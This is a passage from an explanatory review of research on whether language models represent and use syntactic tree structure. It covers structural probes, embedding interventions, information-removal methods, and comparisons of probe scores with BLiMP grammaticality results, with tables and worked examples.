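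It is unclear why the structural probe should recover less tree structure from a model trained on shuffled sentences than from an untrained one. The probe may be unusually sensitive to something in this model, but a technical fault, such as pairing embeddings with the wrong words, would also produce random trees and remove the effect of distance. The test is weak evidence that word order makes the trees recoverable until someone repeats it, preferably alongside the version of RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues trained on ordinary sentences.

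### Which cues remain

The table lists the possible shortcuts, the best evidence that each is insufficient, and what it may still explain.

| Cue | Evidence that it is not enough | What it may still explain |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised words | BERT's lead on pseudowords | High scores of parser-like probes, even on a model trained on random words |
| Nearness | Probes far above position baselines; steady accuracy on object clauses | Errors when adverbs or other nouns intervene |
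| Meaning and word-specific grammar | BERT's lead on pseudowords | Part or all of the 15.4-point drop |
| Predictability | Almost no effect of surprisal | Very little |

Parts of speech combined with word order are harder to rule out as an explanation for the probe's trees. Pseudoword sentences keep the function words and endings from which a model can infer parts of speech, and rules such as "link an article to the next noun" recover many of the links in English sentences. The effect of number agreement suggests that the trees depend on more than parts of speech and word order, but it concerns only one kind of link.

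A direct test of whether the probe relies on parts of speech would use sentences with the same parts of speech in the same order but different trees. In "She ate pizza with friends", "with friends" attaches to "ate", but in "She ate pizza with anchovies", "with anchovies" attaches to "pizza". Readers tell these apart by meaning, which the pseudoword test was designed to remove. The probe could still use parts of speech in that test, and a test that prevents this may have to include semantic cues. Using meaning to find the right tree is also part of ordinary parsing, so a probe's sensitivity to meaning does not by itself show that the model lacks syntax.

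## Interventions that change the geometry and watch the output

A structural probe recovers parse trees from a model's embeddings, but the model's later layers may not use any of the features the probe uses. Researchers can test this by running the model up to some layer, changing the embeddings so that the probe produces a different tree, and passing the result through the remaining layers. If those layers use the same features as the probe, the output should change to fit the new parse. If only the probe's tree changes, the probe and the model probably depend on different features.

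The test works best with sentences that have two valid parses, because each parse implies a different output. In "I shot the elephant wearing my pajamas", the last three words can describe either the elephant or the speaker, and the answer to "Who wore the pajamas?" depends on which. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used such sentences to test BERT in *What if This Modified That?*. They edited embeddings towards one parse or the other and called the results *counterfactual embeddings*, because the edited embeddings stand in for what BERT would have computed if it had parsed the sentence differently.

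### Moving BERT from one parse to another

In one test sentence, BERT has to fill the blank in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the missing word is "were", the boy and the dog are both falling. "Dog" then depends on "boy", so the tree distance between them is 1. If the missing word is "was", only the dog is falling, and the sentence joins two clauses, "The woman saw the boy" and "the dog was falling". The path from "boy" to "dog" then runs through "saw" and "falling", so the tree distance is 3.

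To edit the embeddings, the researchers keep the probe fixed and compute its loss with one of these trees as the target. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each embedding so that the probe's distances come closer to the target. With the linear structural probe, if the predicted distance between words i and j is too large, that pair contributes the step

hᵢ ← hᵢ − 2ε BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ)

where ε is a small number. This moves word i towards word j, but only along directions that the matrix B uses. If the predicted distance is too small, the minus sign becomes a plus and the words move apart. The program repeats such steps until the loss stops falling.

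Tucker, Qian and Levy did this for 243 such sentences in BERT-large, editing one layer at a time, and compared the probability of plural words such as "were" with that of singular words such as "was". They also used 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". An adverb such as "immediately" in the blank makes "the vet" the subject of "ran", while a word such as "she" makes it the object of "scratched".

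The interventions used four probes: Hewitt and Manning's linear probes for distance and depth, and two distance probes that pass the embeddings through a neural network with two or three layers. Edits made with the distance probes changed the predictions as expected, though the linear one had a weaker effect. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect. With the three-layer probe, editing any layer from 4 to 21 toward the "were" parse made plural words more likely than editing it toward the "was" parse. In the sentences about the vet, the choice of parse had the expected effect on adverbs when layers 5 to 19 were edited.

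This is evidence that BERT uses grammatical structure to fill the blank. It is weaker evidence for the specific geometry that Hewitt and Manning described, because the most effective probe can bend the space before measuring distances. But a powerful probe is less of a problem here than in ordinary probing. If the probe had learned to parse by itself from features that BERT ignores, its edits would not have moved BERT's predictions in the right direction.

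A version of BERT further trained to answer questions responded differently. In "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", the desperate people may be the men alone or both groups. The edits changed the probe's tree as intended, but the choice of layer affected the model's answer more than the choice of parse did. Tucker, Qian and Levy suggested that this model may not use the syntactic information the probe detects, though they acknowledged they had not proved it.

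### Redundant copies of the tree

Another explanation is that an embedding contains two copies of a word's place in the parse tree, and the probe learns to use one while the later layers use the other. Edits guided by the probe would then change only the probe's copy, and the output would stay the same even though the model uses syntax.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found signs of such redundancy in BERT-base. They estimated how much information each 384-number half of an embedding contains about a word's depth in the tree. In layer 4, the estimates were 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for one half, 2.6 for the other and 2.7 for the whole embedding. Most of the depth information in each half is therefore also in the other.

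They applied dropout to each probe's inputs during training so that it would use all the copies instead of depending on one. With 40% dropout, edits from the depth probe also changed BERT's predictions, so the earlier contrast between distance and depth seems to have come from the probes. The edits now affected the question-answering model too. The effect was strongest for sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall", and weaker for relative clauses and for "The girl saw the boy with the telescope".

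Dropout explains only part of the difference from the 2021 results. Even without dropout, a distance probe had a small effect on the question-answering model, and this effect was smaller when the researchers trained the probe for 30 passes through the data, as in the earlier study, instead of up to 100. Dropout also made the probes worse at parsing, so the probe that parses best is not necessarily the best guide to what the model uses.

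Tucker and colleagues also tested whether editing embeddings towards the correct parse would help the question-answering model. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the singular "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Edits to layer 4 improved the model's score on 288 questions of this kind.

The edits had almost no effect on two other models, which predict whether one sentence follows from another. For ambiguous sentences, both models always predicted that the second sentence followed, and no edit shifted their probabilities by more than 1%. On a set of unambiguous sentences, edits towards the correct parse made no significant difference either, but one of the models was already right 99% of the time on that set and had almost no room to improve. Edits towards a wrong parse would have been a better test.

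### Parse states in GPT-2

Because GPT-2 works from left to right, Eisape and colleagues edited its embeddings towards unfinished parses. They described an unfinished parse by the state of a parser that keeps a stack of words. At each step, the parser either links the top two items on the stack or moves on to the next word. After "Even though the band left the party", the parser can link "party" to "left" or leave "party" unlinked as the possible subject of a later verb, such as "went".

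They trained three probes to predict these choices from GPT-2's embeddings. One of them is geometric. It takes the structural probe's distance δ between the top two items and computes

P(move on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − τ) / β))

If the threshold τ is 1.5 and β is 0.5, a distance of 2.5 gives a probability of 0.88 and a distance of 1 gives 0.27, so the probe tends to link words that are close together. It compares the words' depths to determine the direction of the link. Another probe feeds the two embeddings into a small neural network, with no assumptions about distances. The remaining probe does not use the stack.

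Eisape and colleagues then edited the embeddings towards one parse state or the other and measured the probability of continuations such as "went on". Edits from the neural-network probe had the expected effect in several layers of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. The effect was greatest in layer 2 of the smallest model, where continuations that need "party" to be unlinked became about eight times as likely on average. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats is a factor of about 20.) Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms, as an eightfold increase from 0.1% to 0.8% would be. The effects on control continuations, which fit both parses or neither, were harder to interpret.

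Edits from the geometric probe did not have the expected effect, even though the researchers trained the probes for this experiment with dropout. GPT-2 may represent unfinished parses in some form other than distances, or it may use distances that the formula above converts poorly into a parser's choices. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-2 uses syntactic information, but not that it uses tree distances.

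### Do the edits create unnatural embeddings?

An edited embedding may be one that the model would never compute for any sentence. Image classifiers illustrate the risk. Researchers can use gradients to find changes to a picture that are invisible to people but make a classifier mislabel it. Such errors are poor evidence of how the classifier recognises ordinary pictures.

Tucker, Qian and Levy reply that both parses of their sentences are valid, so their edits move the model between legitimate readings rather than towards an error. But an edited embedding can produce the right tree in the probe and still be far from any that BERT computes. Plain gradient steps with a linear probe would change only the features that the probe uses. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each coordinate, so their edits could also move embeddings in directions that the probe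 ignores.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows how such an intervention can go wrong in a much simpler model. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, trained the model to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The embeddings for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an embedding along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the pictures became garbled. Some of these lines crossed another part of the curve, and at the crossing the car jumped to the position represented there.

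The edits to BERT seem to do more than damage it. Edits towards the two parses affected its predictions differently, in the order that grammar implies, and general damage would not produce that order. Edits towards the correct parse also improved its answers to questions. But this improvement shrank when Tucker and colleagues combined the highest dropout with the strongest edits, which they suspect made the embeddings unnatural.

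The edits may also have affected the predictions too directly, because they changed every embedding in the sentence, including the blank's, from which BERT computes the missing word. If the probe associates the "were" tree with features of plural verbs, an edit towards that tree could push the blank's embedding towards "were" without the model using any relation between "boy" and "dog". Editing every embedding except the blank's would test this.

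### Removing information

Researchers can also remove syntactic information and check whether the predictions get worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the embeddings that BERT-base passes to its word-prediction step. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the directions the classifier used. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

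The table shows how often BERT then predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time, which is high because the word itself was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency relation | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
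| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

BERT clearly needs part-of-speech information, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. It does not seem to need phrase boundaries at this stage, although a linear probe finds them with more than 80% accuracy. Phrase boundaries may have mattered in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much damage removing the property did.

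The results are least clear for the type of relation between a word and its head, the property closest to the parse tree. Elazar and colleagues concluded that this information is important for predicting words. But their procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, they hid the word that BERT had to predict. The procedure then removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the space contains. Accuracy fell from 57% to 4.67% with both this removal and random removal, so the experiment provides no evidence about dependency relations in particular.

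*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests methods that disturb the embeddings less. In two comparisons on masked words, the random control left accuracy within half a percentage point of the original 57%, while removing the targeted information lowered it to between 34% and 48%. Because the control did so little damage, a drop after removing a property is much better evidence that the model uses that property.

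LEACE makes a property undetectable to any linear classifier while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied it to every layer of small transformers they had trained from scratch to translate sentences or convert them into logical formulas. The test sentences combined familiar structures in new ways. In one test, the models solved about half the cases, but they did much worse after LEACE removed information about phrase boundaries or dependency relations.

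A drop in accuracy in these experiments shows only that the model depends on the information, not that it uses it as grammar would predict. Editing the representation towards a specific alternative reveals more about how the model uses the information. Ravfogel, Prasad, Linzen and Goldberg made edits of this kind in 2021 and reported that a model's representation of relative clauses affects its predictions of verb agreement.

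### Directions chosen for their effect

A structural probe is fitted to parse trees, and the directions it finds may or may not affect the model's output. *Distributed alignment search* instead looks for a direction that changes the output, and researchers then have to work out what that direction represents.

The search needs pairs of sentences that differ in one detail with a known effect. After "I know that she smiled at", a word such as "it" should follow. After "I know what she smiled at", the sentence can end, because "what" already serves as the object. Let b be an embedding from one sentence, s the corresponding embedding from the other, and a a direction of length 1. The method replaces b with

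b + ((s − b)·a) a

which swaps in the other sentence's value along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If b = (3, 1), s = (1, 5) and a = (0, 1), the result is (3, 5). Training adjusts a until the swap makes the model predict the word that belongs to the other sentence.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, used this method on GPT-2 and two other small left-to-right models. They used simple sentences such as "I saw what she got" to find directions, then tested those directions on sentences with two verbs. The directions had a larger effect where the model readily accepts a missing object, as in "I know what she looked down and saw", than where it does not, as in "I know what she hates art and loves". Because the search might find just any direction that separates the examples, they repeated it with the answers swapped and subtracted the effect of the resulting direction.

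The search can still overfit its training sentences. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found that the search's directions failed to generalise to sentences with new vocabulary and new templates. Activation patching, which involves no training and copies the whole output of one part of the model from one sentence to another, did generalise. In Pythia 1B, it identified three attention heads that help the model handle missing objects in seven constructions. Strengthening these heads maintained or raised accuracy on most tests of whether the model prefers grammatical sentences of this kind.

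Both studies measure the models' predictions, so they are better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy. But neither tests whether the directions or heads are related to tree distances. A single direction can switch a model between two constructions without representing the rest of the tree.

### Redirecting syntax heads

Some attention heads in GPT-2 attend from a verb to its subject more often than word order alone would explain. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested whether four of these heads determine which noun the smallest GPT-2 treats as the subject. After "The woman by the window is", the word "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. They forced the four heads to attend from "is" only to "window" and measured how the model's predictions changed.

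Their score for the model's preference is 1 if the model behaves as it does after "The woman is" and 0 if it behaves as it does after "The window is". Suppose "amused" gets 90% of the two words' combined probability after "The woman is", 10% after "The window is" and 70% after the full sentence. The score is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Redirecting the syntax heads lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, but the model still favoured the true subject. Timkey and Linzen also ran the intervention on random sets of four other heads. The random heads had a larger effect on this score in 12.3% of simulations, so the syntax heads' effect was not reliably stronger at the 5% threshold the researchers had set. On their other measure, which covers the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations, so the syntax heads' effect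 was reliably stronger.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may reach the prediction by other routes. Tucker and colleagues similarly found redundant information within embeddings. Timkey and Linzen used 48 sentences of a single type, so heads for other relations, or in other models, may matter more.

### An intervention that measures only geometry

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, also report causal effects, but their effects are on probe distances and not on predictions. They fitted structural probes to 13 left-to-right models and compared three kinds of question:

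- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In the parse trees of all the questions, the person eating is one link from the verb "eat" or "ate". Compared with the "see" question, the probe's distance between these two words was longer in the "expect" question and shorter in the "think" question in most layers of all 13 models, typically by 0.1 to 0.3. Chen and Chin relate these differences to *phases*. In one of Noam Chomsky's theories of grammar, phases are parts of a sentence that become closed to most further operations once complete. On Chen and Chin's account, "he" and "ate" are closer in the "think" question because they belong to the same completed clause.

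They then replaced the embedding of "expect" with that of a verb like "think" in an early layer, without changing the words of the sentence. If phases explain the distances, "him" and "eat" should move closer together in later layers, while "what" and "him" should move apart. The reverse swap should have the opposite effect on both distances. All four changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models.

The experiment shows that the embedding of the main verb affects the later geometry of other words. Chen and Chin leave open whether that geometry then affects what the model predicts.

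### Word senses

Coenen and colleagues joined sentences to change a word's context, then measured the word's embedding. Testing whether the model uses the embedding's position requires moving the embedding itself and measuring the model's predictions. For "The dog's bark was", a researcher could subtract the average embedding of "bark" in the dog sense and add its average in the tree sense. If GPT-2 uses this difference, "rough" should become more likely and "loud" less likely. Even then, the effect might be small because later layers can still attend to "dog's".

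One of the directions Boguraev and Mahowald studied, in layer 6 of GPT-2, affects whether the model accepts a missing object later in the sentence. To find out what the direction represents, they computed the positions along it of words in 100,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg's books. At one end, "and" tended to link successive events, as in "crept up and stolen", and at the other it tended to join items in a list, as in "meat and bread".

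The effect on predictions is causal evidence about the direction, but interpreting the direction as separating two senses of "and" depends on reading example passages. Such readings can mislead, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. Boguraev and Mahowald call their own analysis qualitative and say they cannot rule out simpler explanations, such as whether the verb before "and" takes an object. The direction also separates other words, with "to" and "for" at one end and "or" and "nor" at the other, so it is not specific to the senses of "and".

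### A curve that controls line breaks

The number of characters so far in a line of text is easier to study because researchers know its exact value at every point. A model continuing text with a fixed line width has to track this number to know when to start a new line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A linear formula could still predict the count almost perfectly, so a good linear fit did not show that the model represents the count along a straight line. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve had a large effect only where the next item in the text was a line break. In a sentence with 42 characters on the current line, the researchers then subtracted the average embedding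 for 42 and added the average for another count. Editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Because both averages came from embeddings the model computed for real text, this edit was less likely than a series of gradient steps to produce an unnatural embedding.

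## Comparing probe scores with grammatical behaviour

Interventions test whether one model uses the features that a probe reads, but researchers can also compare many models. If language models rely on tree-shaped geometry to handle grammar, we might expect the models whose embeddings yield the most accurate parse trees to make the fewest grammatical mistakes. Testing this requires a score for the trees, such as UUAS, and a score for grammar that does not depend on a probe.

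### The BLiMP test

The usual grammar score comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a test with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one detail that makes one grammatical and the other not, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

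For a left-to-right model, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. For a masked model, researchers hide one word at a time and multiply the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words.

A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. Twenty people then judged five pairs from each set. Their majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched it 88.6%. The table shows five of the 12 phenomena, with percentage accuracy for people, GPT-2 and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences.

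| Phenomenon | Example | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
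| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 phenomena | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model has no parse trees, yet it gets four in five pairs with irregular forms right. Some of BLiMP therefore requires little more than statistics about short phrases. Words after the critical one can also help. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model may give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" because "numerous" is likelier after "are" than after "is", even if the model gives "are" no higher probability than "is" after "The cats".

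### Thirty-two models and a control probe

Agarwal and colleagues compared BLiMP accuracy with probe scores across their 32 models, which had between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were left-to-right models, seven were bidirectional and four were versions of T5.

The team used three syntax probes: the ordinary structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's version with a rotation and stretching factors, and a *head-word probe*. The head-word probe also computes distances, but its training rewards it for placing each word closest to the word it depends on. Its score is the share of words for which it picks the right one. For each model, the researchers took the probe from the layer that worked best on newspaper text and applied it to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair. They then fitted a line through the 32 models:

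BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

A positive slope β₁ alone would not show that trees help with grammar, because a model with better embeddings overall might do well on both scores. The team therefore added a control probe, which learns to predict the distance between two words' static GloVe vectors. It trains only on pairs with the same part of speech, so it cannot succeed by telling nouns from verbs. To check that the probe ignored context, the team ran it on 500 words, each in ten different sentences. A word's transformed embedding hardly changed from one sentence to the next.

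The table gives the results for BLiMP as a whole. The control probe appears twice because the researchers trained it once on the layers they had chosen for the structural probe and once on those for the head-word probe.

| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural with rotation | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
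| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS ten points higher tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If the two scores were unrelated, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up 11.7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. R² is the share of the differences in BLiMP accuracy that the line accounts for. Adjusted R² allows for chance and can fall below zero. None of the syntax probes reliably predicted overall accuracy. The only significant result came from the control probe, which uses no information about parse trees.

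The researchers also tested each phenomenon separately, correcting for multiple tests. They count 13 phenomena because they treat the choice of nouns that fit a verb's meaning as a separate one. Anaphor agreement was the only phenomenon that any syntax probe predicted. For the structural probe, the slope was 0.165, the corrected p-value 0.019 and the adjusted R² 0.268. The version with a rotation predicted it slightly better, and the head-word probe did not predict it. No syntax probe predicted subject-verb agreement or filler-gap sentences, although these seem to depend most directly on links between distant words.

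Agarwal and colleagues distrust the result for anaphor agreement because the control probe produced a similar one. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms (corrected p = 0.009, adjusted R² = 0.299). They argue that if a probe without syntax can predict performance on a grammar test, a single correlation of this kind is not evidence that syntactic representations explain behaviour.

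The argument works only by analogy, because the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement itself. When the control probe was added to the regression, the structural probe's slope was almost unchanged at 0.168 and still significant (p = 0.040). The control probe's correlation with irregular forms may not be an accident, since choosing between "broke" and "broken" requires knowledge of a particular word, and the control probe measures how well a model's embeddings preserve information about particular words.

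A better reason for caution is that anaphor agreement is easy. GPT-2 already scored 99.6% on it in 2019. If most of the 32 models are close to 100%, a few weak ones can determine the slope.

### Single links and single sentences

A whole-tree score may be too coarse, because a minimal pair usually depends on one link. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the model has to connect "aggravate" to "prints" and ignore "vase". Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the structural probe recovered this critical link in the pairs that the model got right. They used two difficult sets on subject-verb agreement and two on filler-gap sentences, where the critical link joins a word such as "what" to the verb whose object it is. They had to drop most of the agreement pairs, leaving 236 and 345 of the original 1,000 in each set, because their annotation scheme often links the subject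 to a verb other than the one that agrees with it.

On three of the four sets, most models and their probes were either both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time.

A match rate near one half is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model are each right. Suppose the probe finds the critical link in 40% of the sentences and the model gets 80% of the pairs right. If the two are unrelated, they match in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of cases. If the model is right whenever the probe finds the link, which is the strongest relation these figures allow, they match in 60%. The range that Agarwal and colleagues report could therefore be consistent with anything from no relation to the strongest possible one. A correlation between the two outcomes, computed for each model, would distinguish these cases. The agreement sets also contain the kind of intervening noun that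 causes errors in tree probes, so many mismatches may be cases where the probe fails and the model succeeds.

The researchers also compared, within each model, the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model got right and pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had a reliably higher average for the correct pairs in at least five models. This test is weak where a model does well, since a model with 98% accuracy gets only 20 pairs wrong in a set of 1,000. The templates weaken it further because they give the sentences in a set much the same structure, so their trees are about equally easy to recover.

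### How much a missing correlation can show

The study gives good reason not to use a model's UUAS to predict how well it will do on BLiMP, but it is much weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. The figures for the structural probe imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 32 independent models would fail to detect it about six times in ten. The models in this study are not independent, because they include five Llamas and four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. The head-word probe's slope of zero is stronger evidence against a close relation.

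A correlation is also hard to detect when the scores barely differ. In a separate comparison, Warstadt and colleagues found that four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, scored within about a point of 84%. Probe scores can also be close together. Chen and Chin tested 13 left-to-right models, and each model's best UUAS was between 56% and 67%. At a slope of 0.133, that range corresponds to 1.5 points on BLiMP.

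Some of the BLiMP scores may be unreliable too. Three of the 32 models are ELECTRA discriminators, which learn to spot replaced words instead of predicting words. Agarwal and colleagues do not explain how they obtained sentence probabilities from these models, and three unusual scores can distort a line fitted to only 32 points.

Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero would not show that any particular model does not use its geometry. If a model needed reasonably good trees to handle agreement, and all 32 models had them, every model would depend on its trees, but the remaining differences in UUAS would not affect grammatical behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, which test this dependence more directly. In other studies, interventions changed some models' predictions.

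Something similar seems to happen with attention. In BERT, some attention heads specialise in attending from a word to its grammatical neighbours. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-base from scratch and tracked how well these heads matched the parse tree. The match rose abruptly, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb soon afterwards. But across 25 fully trained copies that differed only in their random starting values, a better match was not associated with better grammar (the number of copies is from Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*).

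Chen and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss that grew with the attention between linked words. Neither the specialised heads nor the rise in BLiMP accuracy appeared. Rewarding such attention throughout training helped at first but made the final model worse. Both results fit a threshold, above which a model gains nothing from more of this structure. The penalty may have done other damage, because linked words also help a model guess a missing word's meaning. The experiment also changed attention, not the distances that a structural probe measures. Still, relying on the missing correlation between models would have led to the wrong conclusion about what they need.

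### Building the tree layer by layer

Two models can also produce equally good trees in different ways, which a score from the best layer doesn't show. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya and colleagues (2025) traced the order in which the parts of a tree appear. They divided the parse trees of 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences into a main structure and smaller parts. In "The concert caused a major stir", the main structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir". The smaller parts are the subject phrase, "The concert", and the object phrase, "a major stir".

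For each layer, the researchers fitted a structural probe to a weighted average of the embeddings up to that layer, and calculated a separate UUAS, S(ℓ), for each part of the tree. They summarised its growth by the *expected layer*:

E = Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by the improvement each layer brings. If the UUAS of the main structure starts at 40% and reaches 50%, 80% and 90% in the first three layers, the improvements are 10, 30 and 10 points. The expected layer is then (10 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 50 = 2.

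In BERT-base and BERT-large, the main structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested. Someya and colleagues conclude that BERT builds trees from the bottom up, first grouping words into phrases and then attaching the phrases to the verb. In two sizes of GPT-2, the phrases and the main structure appeared at about the same depth. The order in BERT may partly reflect linear distance, since links within a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the main verb, and probes recover short links more easily.

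Someya and colleagues then compared this timing with behaviour on 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base chose the right sentence in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. The main structure appeared earlier in failures than in successes in BERT-base, but later in BERT-large. The researchers suggest that there is a best point in the intermediate layers to join the phrases, and that both models fail when they do so too early or too late.

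The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other. The published error bars show how much the results varied across five refits of the probe, but not how much they would vary with another 16 sentences. Opposite results in two closely related models are also what one would expect from chance.

In the published examples, BERT-base failed on "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", and BERT-large failed on the same sentence with "senators". The intervening noun in both is plural, like the subject, so a model that linked the verb to the wrong noun would still choose "avoid". A badly built tree therefore does not explain these errors. A larger set of failures, with singular and plural intervening nouns kept apart, would be a much better test.

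### Evidence from 2026

Several studies from 2026 are relevant to the gap between probes and behaviour, though none repeats the 32-model regression on larger models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and this share was similar for all phenomena. Behaviour varied much more across phenomena. On BLiMP, the median model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on island effects and several other phenomena that involve meaning.

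Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues. The support is fairly weak, because a study counts as a success whether its probe works well or only better than a baseline. The share of successes could stay the same even if probe accuracy followed behaviour closely. The review also found that models that do well on one phenomenon tend to do well on the others, so BLiMP accuracy seems to reflect a general ability, which rises with model size and the amount of training data.

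Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, measured probe scores and grammatical behaviour on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who would leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer only for the "told" sentence. The researchers wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind, and tested seven models with up to 14 billion parameters.

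When asked to choose the correct paraphrase, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, was right on 95.8% of the "told" items but only 58.3% of the "promised" items. A linear probe on its embeddings identified the right person in every item of both kinds. The embeddings thus seem to contain information that the model often fails to use, at least where the nearest noun is the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues also applied the model's own word-prediction step to the embeddings at each layer. At the best layer, this step was right on 79.2% of all items, the same as the model's average over two kinds of question, so the probe may be using directions that the prediction step does not. Steering embeddings along the probe's direction had no effect on the answers.

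These figures favour the probe, because its score is the best over all layers and several combinations of words, while the score for behaviour is an average. In the six smaller models, the probe's success on "promised" items also depended on having seen the same verb in training, so it had probably learned which verbs behave like "promise" rather than who leaves. It worked on new verbs only in Qwen3-14B, so the clearest evidence comes from 24 items in one model. The probe also did not measure tree distances.

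Sentence probability may also miss some of what a model represents about grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On BLiMP, the probe picked the grammatical sentence more often than probability did, and its scores correlated only weakly with probability. The probe did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it detects something closer to grammar. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability did better than the probe in all four models tested.

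In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the average embedding of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones, and scored new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. On BLiMP pairs, these scores were up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones. The difference correlated at 0.79 with the logarithm of model size. Such a trend is much easier to see across this wide range of sizes than among models with similar scores.

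Nobody has yet connected this grammaticality direction to parse trees. Li and Kim propose checking whether probes for tree structure fail on sentences a model places on the ungrammatical side, and then testing whether changing the tree structure moves a sentence across the boundary.
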